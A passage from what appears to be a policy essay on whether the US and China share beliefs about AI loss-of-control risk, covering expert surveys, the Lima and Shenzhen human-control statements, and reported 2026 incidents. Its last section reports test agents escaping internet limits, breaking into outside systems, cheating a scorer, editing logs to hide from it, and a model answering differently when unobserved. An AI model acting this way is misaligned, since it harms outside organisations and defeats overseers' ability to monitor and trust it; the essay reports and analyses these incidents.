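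Some of the American evidence is also out of date. One of the richest documents in the sample was Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the new administration avoids the word "safety", but they point to continuities in other areas, such as export controls and a limited willingness to negotiate with China. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts IDAIS and has an interest in finding common ground. The findings could still be right, but because the grading relied on the researchers' judgement, it would be useful for a more sceptical team to repeat it.

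### How much is a signature worth?

People who accept an invitation to discuss extreme risks from AI are likely to be worried about them already. Three of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement worked for the Safe AI Forum itself. So the signatories' agreement is weak evidence of what most Chinese or American scientists think.

But a government can learn something from an unrepresentative list of signers. It matters more whether they have influence and whether they have something to lose by signing. Zhang Peng signed on to red lines that would subject his own company, Zhipu, to registration and audits. Two months later, Zhipu joined the safety pledges that companies made at the Seoul summit, although China's government did not join the states' declaration there. Some people outside the group have reached similar conclusions. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, who briefed the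 Politburo on AI in April 2025 and did not sign, warned that July that AI could escape control if it repeatedly improves itself.

Chinese participants may also be unable to speak freely, though there is no good public evidence of how far this is true of these dialogues. In the 1980s, Soviet scientists privately admitted doubts about nuclear winter that they left out in public. Chinese experts also have reason to be careful with Americans. Former US officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026).

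Political control changes what an American official can learn from the signatures, but it does not make them worthless. If Chinese scientists are free to say what they think, a signature is evidence of the scientist's own view. It is weaker evidence of that view if they need official approval, but it then shows that somebody in the government was willing to let the warning appear. That person might have approved it out of fear of AI, or in the hope that it would slow American companies down.

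Governments can also disown anything their experts agree to. Defenders of unofficial dialogue see this as an advantage, because participants can try out wording that no diplomat could risk. If the wording works, leaders can adopt it later, but until they do, neither government can treat the text as the other's position. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the presidents' summit in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement. The red lines therefore remain the position only of the scientists who signed them.

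The scientists have also put more effort into reaching Beijing than Washington. Two of the four dialogues took place in China, and both included meetings with senior Chinese officials. None took place in the United States, and IDAIS reports no meeting with American officials at any of them. MIRI has tried to tell Americans what Beijing has heard and said by publishing a list of Chinese statements, but MIRI campaigns to halt advanced AI. Its list quotes Xi's sentence about loss of control and leaves out the doubts about what he meant.

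## Does disagreement among experts keep governments from a shared belief?

Many scientists disagree with their colleagues who sign joint warnings. A government can therefore find a respected researcher who thinks the danger is remote if it doesn't want to slow down, or one who thinks the danger is close if it wants its rival to slow down.

### How far apart the experts are

The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, dates from October 2023 and covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).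 The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he had declined because many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. About one in seven of those invited responded, so people with strong views may have had a large influence on the results. The choice of respondents can matter a lot. In an extreme case, people arriving at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50% to nearly the same question.

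For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers a more neutral question in mid-2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Adding answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment would raise the 3% to about 10% at most. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis included 4,260 people, about 4% of the 99,516 invited.

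The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. But if one official sees only the first survey and another sees only the second, they will form very different impressions of the field.

Experts disagree partly about what kind of thing AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, about 10% of those contacted, and found that their views formed two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. About 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Field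 concludes that explaining its basic concepts better might help, but the more worried experts may have read about the research because they already found the danger plausible. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. On average, they gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 9% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe here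 could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Even after three rounds, the experts differed most over the likelihood of the worst outcomes. Experts on AI risk may be more worried than other AI researchers. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey, and others joined through professional networks or put themselves forward.

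The newest detailed estimates come from a standing panel that began with 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In a survey in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Experts who agree about the danger of any given system could therefore give very different forecasts because they expect different systems.

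Some experts have since voiced greater alarm. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Two months later, Sandle reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

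Two governments could disagree a good deal about the risk and still both prefer joint restraint. In the payoff example, each state loses 20 in a disaster, and a state prefers joint restraint to racing alone once it puts the risk above 20%. Most of the estimates above are below 20%, but the loss of 20 was an invented figure. If each state instead loses *D*, the threshold is 6/(10 + *D*). A state that puts the risk at 5% therefore prefers joint restraint if *D* is above 110, or 11 times what it would gain by winning. If both governments think a loss of control would be that bad, they will both want joint restraint even if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%.

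### What Chinese researchers think

There is much less evidence from China. About 300 of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked there, and the questionnaire was only in English. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. The students were mostly optimistic, with 80% expecting AI to do more good than harm, but about 61% thought it would not be developed safely unless the United States and China cooperated. Existential risk ranked third among their worries, after surveillance and misinformation. Some of these students will become China's leading AI researchers, but their answers are a poor guide to what today's researchers believe.

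*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had voiced concern about existential risks. One of the best known is Zeng Yi, who signed the IDAIS statements. In February 2026 he told a commentator from the *People's Daily* why safety should be the top priority in developing superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own. Without a good survey, American officials cannot tell whether a tenth of his colleagues share Zeng's views or half do.

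### Forecasters who tried to agree

If experts disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, they should agree after sharing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of this idea, run in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

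The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected that even answering one of the top cruxes would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. Neither group moved much towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued, in an article quoted by Ethical Psychology, that so much new information should have had more effect if ignorance were the cause of their disagreement.

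The remaining disagreement was mostly about the longer term and about who bore the burden of proof. The sceptics thought human extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, while the worried group thought creating something more capable than humans was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise. When the researchers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. So the sceptics also thought AI could do severe harm, but they mainly expected the danger to develop more slowly.

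Later evidence has weakened their case about the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to AI results on several benchmarks that were achieved by 2025, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts also underestimated progress. By mid-2026 both groups had raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In a reversal of the earlier pattern, superforecasters now rate the risk of smaller disasters higher than experts do. The median superforecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert.

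### The sceptical case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against treating loss of control as a special kind of danger. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because people had to reorganise work around it. They argue that a new AI method may appear suddenly, but hospitals, banks and armies adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. An AI system would gain real power only if people gave it power, normally after it had proved reliable in less important work, so people should discover dangerous behaviour while it can do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that engineers can control a misaligned system through ordinary means, such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

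Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field. LeCun has argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the planning ability that human-level intelligence requires, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He expects engineers to make future systems safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. Many researchers have shared his doubts about current methods. In an AAAI survey of 475 people, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

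The OpenAI incident of 2026 poses a problem for both arguments. The agents that got past their restrictions and broke into other systems were still in training and testing, so nobody had yet judged them reliable enough for important work. They also did not need human-level intelligence or a desire to dominate. A sceptic can fairly answer that people stopped them, and that better isolation and tighter permissions might have prevented the incident. It weakens the claim that dangerous behaviour will appear first where it can do little harm, but it does not show that ordinary controls fail when companies apply them properly.

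The sceptical case also gives governments less reason to race, because if AI spreads slowly, the first country to build a powerful system gains no decisive advantage. If winning is worth 5 instead of 10 in the payoff example, a state prefers joint restraint to racing alone once the risk of disaster passes 4%. An official who combines the sceptics' low estimate of the danger with the enthusiasts' high estimate of the prize has a case for racing that neither group makes.

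### Why sharing estimates may not produce agreement

Aumann's theorem seems to suggest that the forecasters should have agreed, because people with the same priors cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. If it is common knowledge between two people that the first person's estimate is 30%, her estimate must be 30% whatever private information she has. The average across all the possibilities left open by their common knowledge is therefore also 30%. By the same reasoning, the second person's estimate must equal that average.

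People can reach that point by talking. In Aumann's four-state example, the event happens in states 1 and 4. The first person knows only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second knows only whether it is state 4. Suppose it is state 1. The first announces an estimate of 1/2, from which the second learns nothing, because the first would say 1/2 in any state. The second announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. If the first person had known that the state was 3 or 4, she would now know it was 3 and say 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, so the second learns that the state is 1 or 2 and also moves to 1/2.

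The forecasters could see each other's estimates, so the second of Aumann's conditions nearly held. Their disagreement therefore more likely comes from their starting assumptions, as their dispute about the burden of proof also suggests. With such different starting assumptions, they could agree on how strong every piece of evidence was and still remain far apart for a long time. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The worried forecaster goes from 20% to 71%, and the sceptic from 0.12% to 1.2%. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence that is about 208 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe, and the same evidence would take the worried forecaster to 98%.

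Governments meet neither condition. The US and Chinese governments have different starting assumptions about technology, companies and each other, and neither publishes an estimate of the risk. If one did, the other would wonder whether the estimate was meant to frighten it. If the two governments wait for their experts to agree, they may therefore wait until the danger is obvious.

### Where the danger begins

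Governments also need to know how far they can safely go, and uncertainty about this can do more harm than uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett showed that if countries know where a catastrophic climate threshold lies, and avoiding it is worth the cost, then "nature herself enforces an agreement", because no country wants to be the one that triggers the catastrophe.

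Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with students in groups of ten. Each player could give up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every chip returned €0.05 to each player. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost a further sum. The four treatments varied what players knew:

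| Treatment | Chips needed | Loss per player if the group fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 150 | €15 |
| Uncertain impact | 150 | Between €10 and €20 |
| Uncertain threshold | Between 100 and 200 | €15 |
| Both uncertain | Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 |

Suppose the threshold is known and everyone gives 15 chips. A player who withholds one saves €0.95 but loses about €15, so nobody has reason to cheat. This is an assurance game, and uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly changes it. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Withholding one chip then raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player saves €1 and loses an expected €0.20 (€0.15 from the added risk and €0.05 in lost return), even though the chip was worth €2 to the whole group.

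The students behaved much as the theory predicts. Barrett and Dannenberg describe cooperation as "virtually assured" when players knew the threshold, even if they didn't know the impact. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Promises also became less reliable, since groups pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged.

With these payoffs, giving the last chip is still worthwhile when the threshold is uncertain, as long as the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around such a cutoff. Other experiments suggest that cooperation suffers most when players don't know how likely each possible threshold is, although early signs that others will contribute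 can help.

Experts do not know which combination of abilities would let an AI system escape control, or how much computing power it would take to produce such a system. A government that forgoes one more training run bears the full loss of ground to its rival, and lowers the risk by an amount that nobody can calculate. It can weigh the two and decide to continue, even if it agrees with its rival that building such a system would be a catastrophe.

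The climate analogy is imperfect, because greenhouse gases from every country add up, whereas one state could lose control of AI by itself. If each government knew exactly where its own systems would become uncontrollable, it would have reason to stop before that point whatever its rival did. But it would also have reason to get as close as possible, so the race might continue almost to that point.

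Governments can agree on a limit when science does not supply one, as climate negotiators did when they adopted 2°C. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks uncertainty about the real threshold would have to be near zero to change countries' incentives, and an agreed number cannot remove that uncertainty. A country that slightly exceeds the agreed limit will probably see no disaster. The red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing have the same weakness, so governments would have to enforce them.

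### Acting without a consensus

Governments have often acted before their experts agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 nuclear test ban while scientists were still arguing about how much harm small doses of fallout did. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987, and both superpowers had signed it by the end of that year. Scientists had not yet firmly established what was causing the hole over Antarctica when the protocol was agreed. Neither step required much sacrifice, because the superpowers could still test underground and chemical companies could develop substitutes.

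Where action was expensive, governments used doubt as a reason to wait. The Reagan administration answered Canada's complaints about acid rain by calling for more research, and Congress did not require large cuts in the pollution until 1990. A tobacco company's internal memo from 1969 included the line "doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how some scientists who had worked for the tobacco industry later disputed the evidence on several other dangers, including nuclear winter and global warming. A government that expects its rival to race could lose a great deal by holding back on AI, so both governments have a strong motive to dwell on the experts' disagreements.

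Even so, a small number of experts can be enough to get a government to start acting on AI safety. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), concern in China began with a few scientists in the late 2010s. They attended Bletchley and signed a statement about extinction, which helped make AI safety a respectable subject for policy, though still less important than economic growth. A well-connected group of experts then created China's AI safety institute. The American government has also acted without waiting for consensus. On 12 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute notes, it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most powerful models, but a government could restrict foreigners' use of AI without any fear of losing control of it.

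Disagreement also makes it harder for each government to work out what the other has been told. If nearly all experts agreed, Washington could assume that Beijing had heard the same warning, no matter whom it asked. But if a third of experts are alarmed and each government relies on one adviser chosen at random, there is only an 11% chance that both hear an alarmed adviser and a 44% chance that they hear opposite advice.

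Governments choose their advisers deliberately. When Chinese state media publish Zeng's warnings in English, an American official may suspect that Beijing picked him to slow American companies down. When an American official quotes a sceptic, Chinese officials may suspect that Washington wanted an excuse to race. Each suspicion could be wrong, but experts disagree enough to make both believable.

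The two governments could reduce this suspicion by each nominating half of a panel and asking every member the same questions, in both languages. The members would probably still disagree, as the forecasters did. But both governments would see the same range of answers, and neither could say that the other had chosen all the experts.

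## What have the United States and China agreed about human control of weapons?

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had never said this together before, and it remains the clearest case of both governments publishing the same words about human control. Governments can make promises like this about their own conduct before their experts agree on how dangerous AI is.

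### The sentence in each readout

Each government published its own account of the meeting, called a readout, and the presidents did not sign a joint text. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's readout from the same day is identical on this point, except that it uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* shows the two side by side.

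The two texts differed more on AI in general. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which was much closer to the American version.

| Subject | American readout, 16 November | Chinese readout, 16 November | Chinese account, 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Both "affirmed" the need for human control | Both "stressed" the need for human control | Both "affirmed" the need for human control |
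| Risks of AI systems | A need to "address the risks" and improve safety | No mention | A need to "deal with risks" and make AI safer |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | No mention | Consider the risks seriously and take a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

For a day, American officials could see that Beijing had endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, but not that it had joined Biden in affirming that AI systems pose risks. An editor may simply have cut the statement about risks.

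The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang, of the state news agency Xinhua, puts the nuclear point at the end of a long sentence about AI governance. The sentence can mean either that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision to keep their use under human control. The difference hardly matters here, since humans have control under both readings, but ambiguity elsewhere could leave two governments with different promises.

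The nuclear clause does not mention AI in either language, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. Journalists made the connection explicit. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) presented the agreement as a choice between humans and machines, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* did so even more bluntly.

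### How China came to agree

The United States, Britain and France had jointly made a similar commitment in 2022, in a paper for that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That same year, the United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.

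Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, but on AI they agreed only to hold talks. On 2 May 2024, an American arms control official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three Western commitments. Neither did so at the time. Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

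China also declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a conference in Seoul that September. At a press briefing after the Lima meeting, a reporter described the declaration as ruling out AI in nuclear launches and asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, what had changed. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and left it to Beijing to explain the change (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting*, 2024).

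The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University may have helped, since their experts had already agreed on the principle. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation in the later rounds, had been Biden's under secretary of defense for policy, according to Brookings. But Washington had adopted the principle as policy by 2022, so if the talks changed a government's position, it was probably China's. Beijing may also have wanted a success to mark the end of Biden's presidency, or preferred a sentence agreed between two leaders to a declaration that other countries had drafted.

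### What the sentence leaves open

The Lima statement covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. The 2022 American commitment also covered actions that *inform* the decision, such as detecting an attack. The difference is large because a leader may freely decide to launch on the basis of a false warning. When Stanislav Petrov's computers falsely reported American missiles in 1983, people still controlled the decision, and the danger was that they would believe the report. A country could let AI interpret radar and satellite data, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response, and still comply with the Lima statement as long as a person gave the order.

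The sentence also does not define control or specify how much time the person must have, what they must be able to check, or whether they must understand the system's advice. A leader who accepted 19 out of every 20 warnings, regardless of the evidence behind them, would stop only one false alarm in 20.

It is also unclear which person must decide. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. A small crew in a bunker would still have had to act, so Perimeter arguably kept a human in control, though not one of the country's leaders. The Soviet government kept the system secret from other countries. Leaders who fear that a surprise attack will kill them before they can respond might want to automate part of a nuclear decision, because a system that can retaliate without them allows them to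 wait before ordering a launch.

The agreement also does not provide for verification. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but not the software setting that determines whether a launch system waits for human approval. Inspectors who examined the software would learn about some of a nuclear power's most closely guarded systems, and engineers could change the setting after the inspectors left. Each government can therefore be confident that the other has made the promise without knowing whether the other is keeping it.

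### Handing over control and losing it

The Lima sentence is about delegation, in which a government chooses to let a machine decide. Loss of control is a different danger because it can happen whatever governments or companies choose. Even if both governments kept humans in charge of every nuclear launch, an AI agent could copy itself out of a company's data centre and resist being shut down. Delegation also does not require advanced AI, since a simple switch connected to a radar could launch a missile.

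An official could support the Lima sentence without believing that AI might ever work against its operators. The official's reason could be that software makes mistakes, or that a president should not give up power to an algorithm. Each government can therefore learn very little from the sentence about whether the other fears losing control of AI.

The two dangers overlap when AI is used for warning and advice, which the Lima sentence does not cover. A misaligned system that supplied intelligence to a leader could mislead him while leaving the formal decision in his hands. A leader who came to approve whatever the system recommended would be close to passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance.

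In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that both countries worry about AI's possible role in nuclear decisions but also want the military advantages it offers in intelligence, targeting and command. She cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of strategic miscalculation and conflict escalation. Two governments can share that worry and still install the systems that cause it, because neither wants its commanders to be slower or less well informed than the other's.

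### Votes at the United Nations

In late 2025, more than a hundred states in the UN General Assembly supported a resolution on the possible risks of building AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

Three of those four governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions, so their votes are not evidence that they had come to favour automation. Nuclear powers often oppose resolutions in which states without nuclear weapons tell them how to run their arsenals. But the American vote would not have reassured a Chinese official who doubted that the Trump administration still stood by Biden's promise. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter in Lima asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI.

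### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that this was their third meeting of the year, that it lasted about an hour, and that the two countries were in dispute over American restrictions on AI chips.

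The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes
- the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
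- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Bessent seems to have used these three phrases to describe a single agreement, but they would restrict armies differently. The first covers *any* military decision, including a drone's choice of a single target. The second and third cover only major actions. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so AI might choose targets freely once a general had ordered the attack. All three go beyond Lima by including conventional weapons, but they are weaker in one respect, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

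The official Chinese account does not confirm any of them. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not mention military decisions. It attributes the sentence about AI to Xi alone, whereas the Lima readouts attributed the sentence about nuclear weapons to both presidents. The Shenzhen readout does attribute to both sides an agreement to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

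Bessent may have overstated a friendly exchange, or Beijing may have accepted the principle but preferred not to publish a limit on its armed forces. A White House document could confirm Washington's wording but not China's acceptance of it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. For now, American officials may believe they have an understanding with Beijing that Chinese officials are unaware of.

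The readout also uses two names for the technology. Xi uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, while Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI. A Chinese reader who did not know about the renaming could think the two men were discussing different things.

During the same visit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This is consistent with the agreement Bessent described, because a president can order his own armed forces to keep humans involved without accepting global rules for AI companies. But companies do most of the work on the most advanced AI, so an agreement limited to armed forces would not cover the most likely sources of a loss of control. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that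 American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration that day, which said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

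### A free promise or a foundation?

A sceptic can argue that the Lima promise required neither president to give anything up, because neither intended to let a machine start a nuclear war. Sullivan came close to conceding this when he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control to AI. The United States had also written a prohibition into a national security memorandum the month before, and Chinese leaders have always kept nuclear weapons under tight central control. Suppose Washington thought there was a 50% chance that Beijing feared a loss of control, and thought the chance of Beijing agreeing to the promise was 98% if it did and 95% if it did not. Beijing's agreement would then have raised Washington's estimate only from 50% to 51%.

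But China took a long time to make the promise, which suggests that it saw a drawback. Beijing had resisted nuclear talks for months, according to GZERO Media, and had passed up earlier chances to endorse the principle. It probably worried that agreeing to one nuclear commitment could lead the United States, which has a much larger arsenal, to press for more. China's acceptance of that risk is some evidence that it meant what it said about nuclear weapons, though not that it feared losing control of AI.

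Sullivan defended the agreement by arguing that governments have to start with basic principles and build from there. He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. On this view, the wording mattered less than showing that officials could negotiate a sentence about AI and get both leaders to endorse it in public.

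The sceptic is right about what the sentence promised, and Sullivan is right about how the two governments issued it. Both governments published nearly the same words within a day, in their leaders' names, so each could be confident that the other knew what they had agreed. Few other statements about AI have achieved this. The same method would work equally well for a sentence about AI systems that escape control, if both governments were willing to write one.

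The two countries have since built only a little on the Lima agreement. Lonergan sees a similar commitment in China's readout of the September 2026 summit in Washington, which affirmed that AI must stay under human control. In Shenzhen, they may have extended the principle to conventional weapons, but without a shared text. According to Ng, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they did agree on what Bessent described, both governments could publish it there in the same words.

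## Did the AI incidents of 2026 show both governments the same danger?

In the summer of 2026, several American companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Some of the companies published long accounts of the break-ins, as did outside investigators. Officials in Washington and Beijing could study the largest break-in at the same time because it became public within days, unlike the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which stayed secret until the 1990s.

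### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and some that got stuck bypassed the limits on internet access and on contact with each other.

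OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs to the others.

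They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found the correct answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the effort did nothing for their scores. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and only simulated its destructive commands.

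The agents did try to hide what they were doing from the program that scored them. They expected it to read the records of their actions, so they researched how to fake, edit or delete those records, which human investigators also depend on. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the records they examined.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. OpenAI also found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting whatever access might help the group. This is more worrying than ordinary cheating because nobody had given them the goal of helping the group.

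The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential material, though the researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. The researchers also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable.

### What Anthropic and others disclosed

On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its model, Claude, had broken into real organisations' systems. It added a fourth in September. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

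In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another version identified a company as real but attacked it on the assumption that it was part of the exercise. A third stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when researchers re-ran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

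Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions. But when researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. A government that read only the July report would have thought that someone's setup mistake caused the incidents.

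According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. By 23 September, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* had listed Google's Gemini among the models that had gone beyond the intended scope of their tests.

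### How near were the misses?

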